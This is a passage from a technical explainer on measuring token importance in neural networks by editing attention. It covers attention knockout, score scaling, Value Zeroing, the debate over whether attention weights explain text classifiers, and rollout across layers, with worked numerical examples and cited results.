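An experimenter can also remove token j before the softmax, by setting its attention score to minus infinity. This makes its weight zero and removes its term from the softmax denominator, so every other weight aₖ becomes aₖ / (1 − aⱼ). Zeroing aⱼ after the softmax and renormalising gives the same result. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first token changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, which are also the results of dividing 0.24 and 0.09 by their sum.

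Geva and colleagues call this operation attention knockout, and it is the usual choice in studies of language models. Like causal masking, it sets attention scores to negative infinity before the softmax, so any model that generates text already has the code for it. The softmax then renormalises the remaining weights, whether or not the paper mentions it. The results therefore have the properties of the renormalised formula, including large importance scores for tokens with high attention weight but little content.

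Rounding can make the two routes differ slightly in practice. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a weight of 0.999 rounds to 1, so dividing by 1 − aⱼ means dividing by zero. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability. Masking the score avoids the problem because the softmax recomputes the remaining weights.

The equivalence between masking a token's score and zeroing its weight with renormalisation also depends on the softmax. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes alternatives such as sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score. In sigmoid attention, setting a score to minus infinity zeroes that weight and leaves the others unchanged, so masking is the same as zeroing the weight without renormalisation.

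Another way to remove a token is to set its value vector to zero while leaving the queries and keys unchanged, so that the layer's attention weights stay the same. This changes the weighted sum by −aⱼvⱼ, exactly as setting the token's weight to zero without renormalisation would. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this method as Value Zeroing.

The equivalence between zeroing an attention weight and zeroing a value vector holds for one query at a time. Each weight belongs to a single query, but all queries use the same value vector, so zeroing the vector in the ordinary way removes the token's contribution at every position that attends to it. Several heads may also share the vector. As Go and Park explain, most current open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen, divide their heads into groups that share keys and values, so zeroing a value removes it from every head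 in the group. Zeroing the vector before adding the bias would also be a different operation, because the bias would remain.

### Why a smaller score may not mean less attention

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) multiplies a chosen token's attention scores by a factor, usually 0.1, in every head and layer before the softmax. The paper calls this suppression, but it reduces the token's attention weight only when the score is positive. A negative score rises towards 0, which increases the weight. Even a score of 0 does not remove the token, because its exponential is 1 and the softmax still gives it a share of the attention.

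Multiplying a token's pre-softmax score by 0.1 to weaken it lowers its attention weight if the score is positive, but raises it if the score is negative. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, scaling the first to 0.2 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.25. With two tokens whose scores are −2 and 0, scaling the first to −0.2 nearly quadruples its weight, from 0.12 to 0.45.

Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax weights, so scores of −2 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 3 and 5, namely 0.12 and 0.88. But multiplying the first score by 0.1 raises its weight to 0.45 in the first case and cuts it to 0.009 in the second. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore respond in opposite ways. By contrast, subtracting a fixed positive amount from the score always lowers the weight, and masking is the limit as the amount grows.

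If aⱼ′ is the weight after scaling, the output changes by (aⱼ − aⱼ′) × (rest − vⱼ). Lowering the weight moves the output part of the way to where full removal with renormalisation would put it, and raising the weight moves it in the opposite direction.

Setting a token's key vector to zero has a similar flaw. It makes the token's score 0, but removing the token requires a score of minus infinity. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 again give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the first key to zero raises its score to 0 and its weight to 0.98, so the token that was meant to be removed gets nearly all the attention.

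In the table, c is the factor that multiplies the score.

| Operation on token j | Its weight afterwards | Other weights | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weight to 0 | 0 | Unchanged | −aⱼvⱼ |
| Set the weight to 0 and renormalise | 0 | Divided by 1 − aⱼ | [aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)] × (z − vⱼ) |
| Set the score to minus infinity | 0 | Divided by 1 − aⱼ | [aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)] × (z − vⱼ) |
| Set the value vector to 0 | aⱼ | Unchanged | −aⱼvⱼ |
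| Multiply the score by c < 1 | aⱼ′: lower if the score was positive, higher if negative | Multiplied by (1 − aⱼ′) / (1 − aⱼ) | [(aⱼ − aⱼ′) / (1 − aⱼ)] × (z − vⱼ) |

### Where and when to apply the edit

The formulas describe one head and one query in one layer. A real experiment has to fix five more settings:

- The query rows. Each row of the table of scores belongs to one token doing the attending. An edit can cover only the last row, which predicts the next token, or every row. If it covers token j's own row, the token can no longer attend to itself, though the residual connection still carries its representation forward.
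- The heads. Geva and colleagues block all the heads of a layer together, while Wahba and colleagues choose particular ones.
- The layers. The range runs from a single layer, through a window (nine layers of GPT-2's 48 in the work of Geva and colleagues), to all of them, as in the method of Deiseroth and colleagues.
- The generation steps. A model that writes a long answer makes one forward pass per token, and the edit can start at any of them.
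- The cache. Keys and values that the model computed before the edit began can stay as they are, or the experimenter can recompute them with the edit in force.

Whether blocking attention has a visible effect can depend on which heads are blocked. For each word, Wahba and colleagues selected the heads that their estimate ranked highest and blocked their attention to the whole image, only in the row that predicts the word. On captions from the COCO image dataset, the log-probability of the word fell by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model. A fall of 1.75 divides the probability by almost six. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

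Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, show that the effect of blocking attention to the image depends on which rows are blocked. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model with 64 layers, to count objects in synthetic pictures. When the model answered directly, blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy if the block began below about layer 44. Blocking the rows that produce the answer had no observed effect at any layer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking those later rows did reduce accuracy. An experimenter who tested only the answer rows of direct answers might have concluded that the model did not need the image.

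Cached states explain part of such differences, because a token that has already attended to the image can pass on information from it. In a second experiment, Osaka and colleagues held the first 64 tokens of the answer fixed and blocked access to the image from the 65th token onward. They did this both with and without letting the question's tokens attend to the image. The visible text was the same in both cases, and only the stored states differed when the block began. In one pair of runs, the block lowered accuracy from 87 to 81 per cent when the question's tokens could attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 per cent when they could not. The two losses differ by 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 15, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

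When a setting combines a layer condition with a step condition, Osaka and colleagues block an edge if either one holds, so the layer condition takes effect from the first answer token, whatever the step condition is. To test late generation alone, they have to switch the layer condition off. Some answers also end before the chosen step, so the block is never applied. Averaging these answers with the rest dilutes the measured effect, so Osaka and colleagues report how often the block was applied.

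### Running the edit

The pseudocode below performs one forward pass with token j masked. The arguments rows, heads and layers set the scope.

```
function masked_pass(tokens, j, rows, heads, layers):
    x = embed(tokens)
    for each layer L:
        for each head h in L:
            q, k, v = project(normalise(x), L, h)
            s = q · transpose(k) / sqrt(d)
            s = s + causal_mask
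            if L in layers and h in heads:
                s[rows, j] = -infinity
            a = softmax(s)              # each row sums to 1
            out[h] = a · v
        x = x + output_matrix(L, out)
        x = x + feed_forward(L, normalise(x))
    return probabilities(last row of x)
```

Comparing the result with a normal pass gives the importance of token j. Replacing the masking line with one that sets a[rows, j] to 0 after the softmax gives the version without renormalisation. Setting v[j] to 0 gives Value Zeroing for all rows. Scaling the scores means multiplying column j by c before adding the causal mask, as Deiseroth and colleagues do. The order matters if c is 0, because 0 times minus infinity is undefined.

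Editing attention weights after the softmax is awkward because fast implementations of attention never store them. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the full table of weights has 100 million entries per head. With 32 heads and two bytes per entry, the table takes 6.4 gigabytes for a single layer. Fast kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention on a graphics processor, avoid the table by working through the keys in blocks. They keep a running sum of the exponentials and a running weighted sum of the values, then divide the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials at the end, so they never compute the normalized weights that an experimenter would edit.

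The inputs to the kernel can still be edited. Many kernels accept a mask, which can set scores to minus infinity, and a value vector can be zeroed before the kernel starts. Since scores are proportional to keys, multiplying a key by 0.1 scales every score in its column by the same factor, as ATMAN requires. Removing a token from one row without renormalising takes two runs of the attention step, one normal and one with vⱼ set to zero. The chosen row is taken from the second run and all other rows from the first.

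Some fast attention kernels accept only a causal mask. The simplest solution is to use the slower standard code, which computes the full attention matrix. Osaka and colleagues ran both of their models this way.

Before measuring importance, it is easy to check that a pass with an empty list of rows reproduces the model's normal output, as it should. If it doesn't, the code has changed something besides the chosen weights. It is also easy to check for rows with every score at minus infinity, which produce undefined numbers that spread through the rest of the network. In a causal model, this happens whenever the edit stops the first token from attending to itself, because it has nothing else to attend to.

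The baseline has to run under the same conditions as the edited pass. Osaka and colleagues found that batch size and how they split the prompt changed some of the model's answers. On one set of 50 images, blocking the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points in one configuration and 28 in the other. They therefore ran each baseline in the same configuration as its knockout.

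## Zeroing attention weights in text classifiers

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers processed a document with a recurrent network and then applied a single layer of attention. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the text and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the label. Three papers from 2019 examined whether this interpretation was justified, and one of them did so by zeroing attention weights.

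These classifiers use attention more simply than a transformer does. An encoder, usually an LSTM that reads in both directions, turns each word into a representation that also reflects its context. The attention layer gives each representation a weight, and the weighted average goes to a final layer that picks the label. A text therefore has one set of weights, and the representations serve as the value vectors.

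### The dispute over heat maps

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. With LSTM encoders, neither expectation held consistently across their datasets, which ranged from film reviews to hospital records.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a mean τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, its mean τ with leave-one-out was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, which can lower τ,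 but this should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace then kept the encoder's output fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but an alternative set that emphasised "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was often close to its maximum of 0.69. Hospital records that the model labelled as showing diabetes were an exception. A few words probably determine the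 label in those cases, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights are "not a primitive". A trained model computes them from the representations, using parameters learned with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any model would produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that searching for alternatives separately for each text made the task too easy, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match. They added that a second explanation would not necessarily make the first false.

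They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions in which every word had the same weight. On the AG News articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the attention weights of such a model is unlikely to matter. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat there.

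Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions while producing different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that alternatives therefore existed under the stricter rules too, although on most datasets, models with large divergences matched the original predictions less closely than the text-by-text search had suggested.

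In their last test, they trained a small network that processed each word without its context, and they fixed its attention weights in advance. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model. The original weights evidently carry information about which words are useful for the task. But a word that is useful to the small network may not have determined the LSTM's answer on a particular review.

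Jain and Wiegreffe, one from each team, look back on the dispute in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain's side accepts that researchers should study the trained attention mechanism rather than one set of weights, but asks why they then show heat maps for a handful of examples. It also accepts that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention reveals which one the model used. Both agree that attention in LSTM classifiers can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model.

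### Removing the item with the largest weight

Serrano and Smith used erasure to measure how much individual representations matter, which rearranging all the attention weights at once does not show. They tested 24 classifiers, made by training six designs on each of four datasets. For Yahoo Answers, the classifiers sort questions into ten topics. For the other three datasets, they predict the rating that goes with a review, with ten classes for IMDB and five each for Amazon and Yelp.

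Half of the designs were hierarchical attention networks, which apply attention to the words of each sentence and then to the resulting sentence representations. The other half were flat attention networks, with one attention layer over all the words of the document. Each kind came with three encoders:

- A recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole sequence.
- A convolutional encoder, which combines each item with at most two neighbours on either side.
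- No encoder, so that the representations receive no context before attention.

Serrano and Smith edited only the final attention layer, which weights sentences in the hierarchical networks and words in the flat ones. They zeroed the chosen weights, renormalised the rest to keep the average from shrinking below its usual size, and reran the classification layer. Since the encoder's output stayed the same, any change in the prediction came from the attention layer. The experiment therefore tests whether attention ranks the encoder's representations correctly, an easier standard than ranking the original words correctly.

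In the single-weight test, they removed the item with the largest weight, then restored it and removed a random other item. They compared the effects of the two removals on the output distribution:

difference = JS(original, without the top item) − JS(original, without a random item)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The difference was positive for the vast majority of texts, as expected if attention indicates importance. Where it was negative, it was usually close to zero, and the two items tended to have similar weights. But many of the positive differences were also close to zero, even when the top item's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4.

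Decision flips gave a similar picture. The table shows the results for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

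The item with the highest attention weight mattered more often than a random one, but removing it left the decision unchanged in 86 to 91 per cent of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these networks usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. On Amazon, where the average review has 4.3 sentences, removing the top sentence flipped the decision in 10.3 per cent of cases and removing a random one in 5.4 per cent. Repetition may be part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

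### Removing items until the decision flips

To test a whole ranking, Serrano and Smith removed items from the top downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. Finding the smallest possible set would mean trying every combination, so they compared four orders:

- Attention weight, from largest to smallest.
- Gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight, from largest to smallest.
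- The product of that gradient and the attention weight.
- A random order.

The attention order usually flipped the decision after fewer removals than the random order, but often after more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient often took slightly fewer still. None of these orders is guaranteed to find the smallest set of weights that flips the decision, so the experiment shows that attention often misses a smaller set, but not how small the smallest set is.

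Attention can be a poor measure of importance in these classifiers because of how they compute logits. Their final layer is linear and the attention weights sum to 1, so a text's logits are the weighted average of the logits that each item would produce alone. Suppose a review has three sentences and there are two possible labels. The margin is the predicted label's logit minus the other label's, so a negative margin favours the other label.

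| Sentence | Attention weight | Margin of this sentence alone | Margin of the review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | −0.14 |
| Third | 0.2 | −3 | 2.1 |

The full review has a margin of 1.1. Removing the first sentence raises the margin slightly, because that sentence supports the label less strongly than the rest of the review does on average. Removing the second sentence flips the decision. Removing sentences in order of attention weight starts with the first sentence, so it takes two removals to flip the decision. Ordering by gradient takes only one, because the gradient depends on how strongly a representation favours the predicted label and therefore ranks the second sentence first. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a sentence supports or opposes the decision.

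By the renormalisation formula, a single removal changes the margin by

[a / (1 − a)] × (margin of the text − margin of the item alone)

where a is the item's weight. Both the weight and the item's own margin count, which fits another of Serrano and Smith's results. When they removed only the top-ranked item, the product order flipped more decisions than attention in all 24 models, whereas the gradient alone flipped fewer than attention in 14. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mostly from texts that need several removals.

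### Why decisions flip so late

Many decisions stayed the same even after most of the items were removed, whatever the order of removal. In several models, the median fraction removed before the decision flipped, or even the lower quartile, was 1 or very close to it. This is most striking in the flat networks, where attention usually covers hundreds of words and most of the weights are tiny. The words that a heat map would highlight were often not enough to account for the decision, and an explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use to a reader even if every one is necessary.

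In machine translation, recurrent encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so that attention appears to pick the wrong word. Serrano and Smith suspected that in a classifier, these encoders might copy the evidence from a few informative words into the representations of many others. If "superb" appears early in a review, for example, the encoder can carry its positive sentiment into the representation of every later word.

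If every representation on its own favours the same label, so does every weighted average of them, and removing items and renormalising the remaining weights cannot change the decision. The decision can then change only when the last item is removed and replaced with the zero vector. The classifier's bias alone then determines the label, so a removed fraction of exactly 1 partly reflects the choice to use the zero vector. Serrano and Smith exclude texts whose decision does not change even after every item is removed.

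Comparing the encoders supports their explanation. Decisions in flat networks flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still with no encoder. In the flat network without an encoder on Amazon, only 0.5 to 12.4 per cent of reviews, depending on the order of removal, needed more than half of their words removed to flip the decision. The single-weight test shows a similar but less regular pattern. The table gives the percentage of texts in which removing the top item flipped the decision.

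| Network | Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Recurrent | 9.2 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Hierarchical | Convolutional | 4.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| Hierarchical | None | 20.7 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 26.4 |
| Flat | Recurrent | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Flat | Convolutional | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Flat | None | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |

Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better, although the product often remained ahead. Decisions flipped faster, but random removal also became more effective, which suggests that some of the faster flipping occurred because these models' decisions were easier to overturn in general. The models were also 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent versions. The flat network on Yahoo Answers was an exception to the trend, perhaps because words such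 as "basketball" identify a topic so clearly that the remaining words are enough.

Jain and Wallace's correlations had also improved with an encoder that kept words separate. In both studies, attention was a better guide to importance when each word's representation contained mainly information about that word.

### From classifiers to language models

Serrano and Smith tested only classifiers, where flipping a decision takes a substantial change. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and almost any edit might change the top-ranked token, so they consider decision flips too coarse for that setting. Their test also counts only support for the winning label, so an item that strongly raised the probability of the second-ranked label would rank low.

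These experiments edited one attention layer with one set of weights, and none of the models was a transformer. In a transformer, the number of weights alone is an obstacle. Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer. They no longer consider attention very useful for explaining single outputs, though they still think it is important for studying how transformers work in general.

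*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent paper on language models, examines prompts that forbid the model to use a certain word. At the moment of the decision, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was nearly the same whether the model used the word anyway (0.011) or obeyed (0.012). The paper treats attention weights as a signal of routing, not as a direct measure of what information the model uses.

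### Sparse attention

If attention spreads too widely to give a short explanation, one option is to replace softmax with sparsemax, which concentrates attention on fewer items. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a finite score, but sparsemax often does. Erasing an item that already has zero weight changes nothing in that layer, so a reader can rule out some representations immediately.

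A word can still affect the output when the representation at its position gets zero attention, because other representations may depend on that word. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how many words influence each representation in LSTMs and small transformers trained on three classification tasks. Their gradient-based measure runs from 0 (a single word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For LSTMs on IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For transformers it was 0.76 and 0.72. So even when attention selected only a few representations, each of them depended on many words.

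On IMDB, the agreement between attention and the importance of the input words also fell as they made attention sparser. They suggest that the encoder responds to sparse attention by mixing more context into each representation. They also write that importance spreads over more words as sparsity increases, but this result is hard to interpret because the correlations they print, from −0.41 to −0.94, imply the opposite under their own definition of the sparsity setting. They mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who used a different measure and found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

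### Training for more diverse representations

Another remedy is to change the encoder. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that LSTM representations within a text tend to point in similar directions. If they were all identical, every set of weights would give the same average.

They measure similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each representation and the mean of all of them. A value near 1 means the vectors lie in a narrow cone. For ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

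To lower it, they added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = −(probability of the correct label) + λ × conicity

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.5 for most datasets. A stricter version changes the LSTM so that it subtracts from each new representation the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones.

The penalty reduced conicity on IMDB from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Mohankumar and colleagues report that the attention weights then ranked the representations more precisely and agreed better with gradients, and that shuffling them affected the prediction. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM had given 28.6 per cent of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11 per cent of the tokens, whereas the new models largely ignored punctuation. People preferred the new attention weights as explanations in 72 per cent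 of Yelp samples, though such preferences measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Some of this gain may come from using less context. On IMDB, a network without context reached 88.3 per cent, almost the same as the LSTM with the penalty. But on Amazon, the LSTM with the penalty scored 92.9 per cent against 87.9 for the network without context, so making representations more distinct does not necessarily remove the benefit of context. The training produces a new model whose attention is easier to interpret, but it does not explain the old model's decisions.

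### The causal objection

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that experiments of this kind cannot provide causal explanations. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which testing whether one variable affects another requires a "surgical" intervention that changes the first variable and holds the other relevant ones fixed.

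Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention cannot meet this condition because it is the last part of a larger system and depends on everything the encoder has computed. They add that the link between words and attention weights is unstable, so the relevant system includes the earlier layers, and the experiments hold only some of its variables fixed. They see the same concern in Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the mechanism that produces them. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour and recommend non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

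The best reply is that a program allows the intervention they rule out. In a classifier with one attention layer, the representations affect the output both by determining the attention weights and by supplying the vectors that the layer averages. An experimenter can wait until the encoder has finished, then overwrite the weights and leave every representation unchanged. Jain and Wallace's shuffling procedure does this explicitly, and Serrano and Smith edit the final attention layer for the same reason. The weights normally depend on the encoder, but an intervention is meant to override a variable's normal causes. The later variables don't have to stay fixed either, since the effect travels through them. Research on network internals has largely proceeded on this basis. For example, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* treats systematic changes to a model's components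 as the way to isolate causes.

The objection still partly applies to broader claims. Since attention weights sum to 1, lowering one must change either the others or the sum. If the other weights are renormalised, their increase causes part of the measured effect. If they are not, the layer receives weights that softmax could not have produced. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, the trained mechanism also might never assign the new weights to that text, so the effect of those weights may reveal little about how the model normally works.

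The larger limitation is that zeroing the weight at the position of "superb" measures the effect of the representation there, not of the word itself. Measuring the word's total effect still requires changing the input.

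## Value Zeroing: one token's share in another's representation

Value Zeroing estimates how much one token contributes to another token's representation within a single transformer layer, and it needs no label or prediction. Hosein Mohebbi and three co-authors designed it in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. In a classifier with one attention layer, the label follows almost directly from that layer's output, but in a transformer the output still has to pass through a residual connection, a feed-forward sublayer and usually many more layers.

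### The procedure

To score the contribution of token j to token i in one layer:

1. Run the model normally and store token i's representation at the end of the layer.
2. Run the layer again on the same inputs with token j's value vector set to zero in every head. All queries, keys and attention weights stay as they were.
3. Pass the result through the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward sublayer.
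4. Take the cosine distance between the new representation of i and the stored one.

C(i, j) = 1 − cos(representation of i without j's value, original representation of i)

Rerunning the layer once with token j's value vector zeroed gives j's score for every token i, so a text of n tokens takes n reruns. The scores form an n-by-n matrix, and dividing each row by its sum turns them into shares. Mohebbi and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance and found the same pattern.

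For a single query, step 2 has the same effect as zeroing the attention weight without renormalisation, but the measurement now comes after the whole layer. The table uses the same three tokens as before, with values (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). Token i's old representation is assumed to be (1, 1), and the example leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward sublayer, so the new representation is (1.38, 1.20).

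| Token j | Attention weight | Representation of i without j | Cosine distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | (1.30, 1.20) | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.15 | (1.08, 1.20) | 0.0075 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.05 | (1.38, 1.00) | 0.0039 | 0.33 |

Value Zeroing zeroes only token j's value vector, rather than removing j's whole input vector from the layer, because the input vector also produces j's query and key. Removing it would change the attention weights, so the change in token i's representation would reflect both the loss of j's content and a new distribution of attention over the other tokens.

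Keeping the weights fixed separates the two effects, but it does not measure how much a token reduces the attention given to the others. The first token in the table gets a share of only 0.04, although it ranked first when the weights were renormalised.

### Norm-based measures

The closest rivals to Value Zeroing calculate a token's contribution from the vectors of a normal run:

- Attention norm, the measure from *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, is the length of the weighted value vector.
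- A 2021 extension by the same researchers adds the residual connection and the first normalisation step.
- GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, also takes in the second normalisation step and combines the layers.
- ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, compares each weighted vector with the attention output and gives the closest ones the largest contributions.

None of these methods includes the feed-forward sublayer, which holds most of the parameters in a BERT-style layer. They need less computation, though, and remain in use. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, uses GlobEnc scores from BERT-type models to decide which words matter.

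### Combining layers by rollout

A matrix for one layer shows which representations a token drew on, but those representations already contain information from other tokens. Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema devised for attention weights in 2020, traces the shares back to the input words by multiplying the matrices of all L layers:

combined matrix = C_L × … × C₂ × C₁

For example, the text "Iron Man is" might pass through two layers. In the first, "Man" draws half of its representation from "Iron" and half from itself, while "is" draws 0.1 from "Man" and 0.9 from itself. In the second, "is" draws 0.8 from "Man" and 0.2 from itself. The combined share of "Iron" in "is" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though "is" never draws on "Iron" directly. The share of "Man" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the share of "is" itself is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

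The multiplication assumes that each row gives the proportions of a mixture, but cosine distances don't measure such proportions. Dividing a row by its sum also discards the overall size of its distances. A token whose representation hardly changes, whichever value is zeroed, gets a row that sums to 1, just like a token that depends heavily on its context.

The diagonal entry C(i, i) measures only what token i gains by attending to itself. The residual connection also carries the token's old representation forward regardless of attention, and no entry in the matrix measures that contribution. Rollout for attention weights assumes that the residual connection and the attention output count equally, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls unjustified.

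Measuring the residual part also doesn't establish how much a model mixes tokens. When the 2021 extension of the attention norm included it, the residual part dominated, and BERT appeared to preserve its tokens more than it mixed them. Mohebbi et al. reply that carrying the old representation forward does not mean preserving a single word, because that representation already contains context from earlier layers.

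### Three tests on BERT

To test Value Zeroing, the team used sentences in which one word determines how to fill a blank. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the correct choice depends on "pictures". The team took 4,276 such sentences from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs that test grammar. They fine-tuned a copy of BERT on half of the sentences and kept the other half for testing. The pretrained model was 96 per cent accurate and the fine-tuned one 99 per cent.

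The first test measured how much of the score for the blank's representation went to the cue. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than attention or any norm-based measure did. Raw attention did worse than random scores. The attention norm did much better, but adding the residual connection and normalisation to the measure made it seem as if BERT could not use the cue at all. Value Zeroing also outperformed the other methods on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two similar models.

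BERT nearly always answers correctly and only the cue shows the number, so information from the cue must reach the blank in at least one layer. A method that detects this in no layer is therefore wrong about at least one of them. But the task does not show which layers carry the information, so a high score in every layer is not evidence that the method is right about each one.

For the second test, the team trained a probe on each layer. Each probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict from the model's internal vectors whether the blank needs a singular or a plural word. They compared the layers' probe results with the cue's scores. The third test compared each word's score, combined over all layers, with how much the probability of the correct answer falls when that word is blanked out of the input. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, with the pretrained model first and the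 fine-tuned one second.

| Method | Correlation with probing | Correlation with blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Attention norm | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Attention norm with residual and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

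The probing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because probe performance rises steadily through the layers, as expected if the residual connection preserves information about number once it has arrived. Ranking the layers by probe performance is therefore the same as ranking them by depth, so a correlation of 0.65 mainly means that the cue's score tends to be higher in later layers. Gradient-based scores had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00 because they are highest near the input.

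Value Zeroing measures what a single layer mixes in, so its scores would be better compared with the rise in probe performance from one layer to the next. The team points to two such rises in the fine-tuned model, at layers 4 and 9, where the cue's score was also higher. With only twelve layers, Value Zeroing's lead over the attention norm could be due to chance.

In the blanking test, Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of all the methods, including the gradient-based ones, but it was still low, at 0.31. This may be partly because most words in these sentences have almost no effect on the verb, so their ranking is largely noise. The scores agree better on the decisive word in a published example, "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99, and Value Zeroing also ranked "pictures" highest, while gradient-based methods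 tended to rank "hat" highest.

The blanking test also compares one erasure method with another, so it would not reveal a weakness they share. Because the test uses the combined scores, a low correlation could come from Value Zeroing, rollout or both.

### Whether the model uses what it mixes in

Value Zeroing measures how much a representation changes, and a representation can change in ways that don't affect the model's answer. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) make this point in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* and therefore combine the method with a test of the model's output. They had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that reveal a person's gender, such as a name, "actor" or "he". Any one of these cues was supposed to be enough to predict the pronoun.

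According to Value Zeroing, BERT built the pronoun's representation mainly from the first cues, starting in its middle layers. GPT-2 relied more on the last cues, most strongly near its final layer. Replacing the names with "he" or "she" did not change this pattern.
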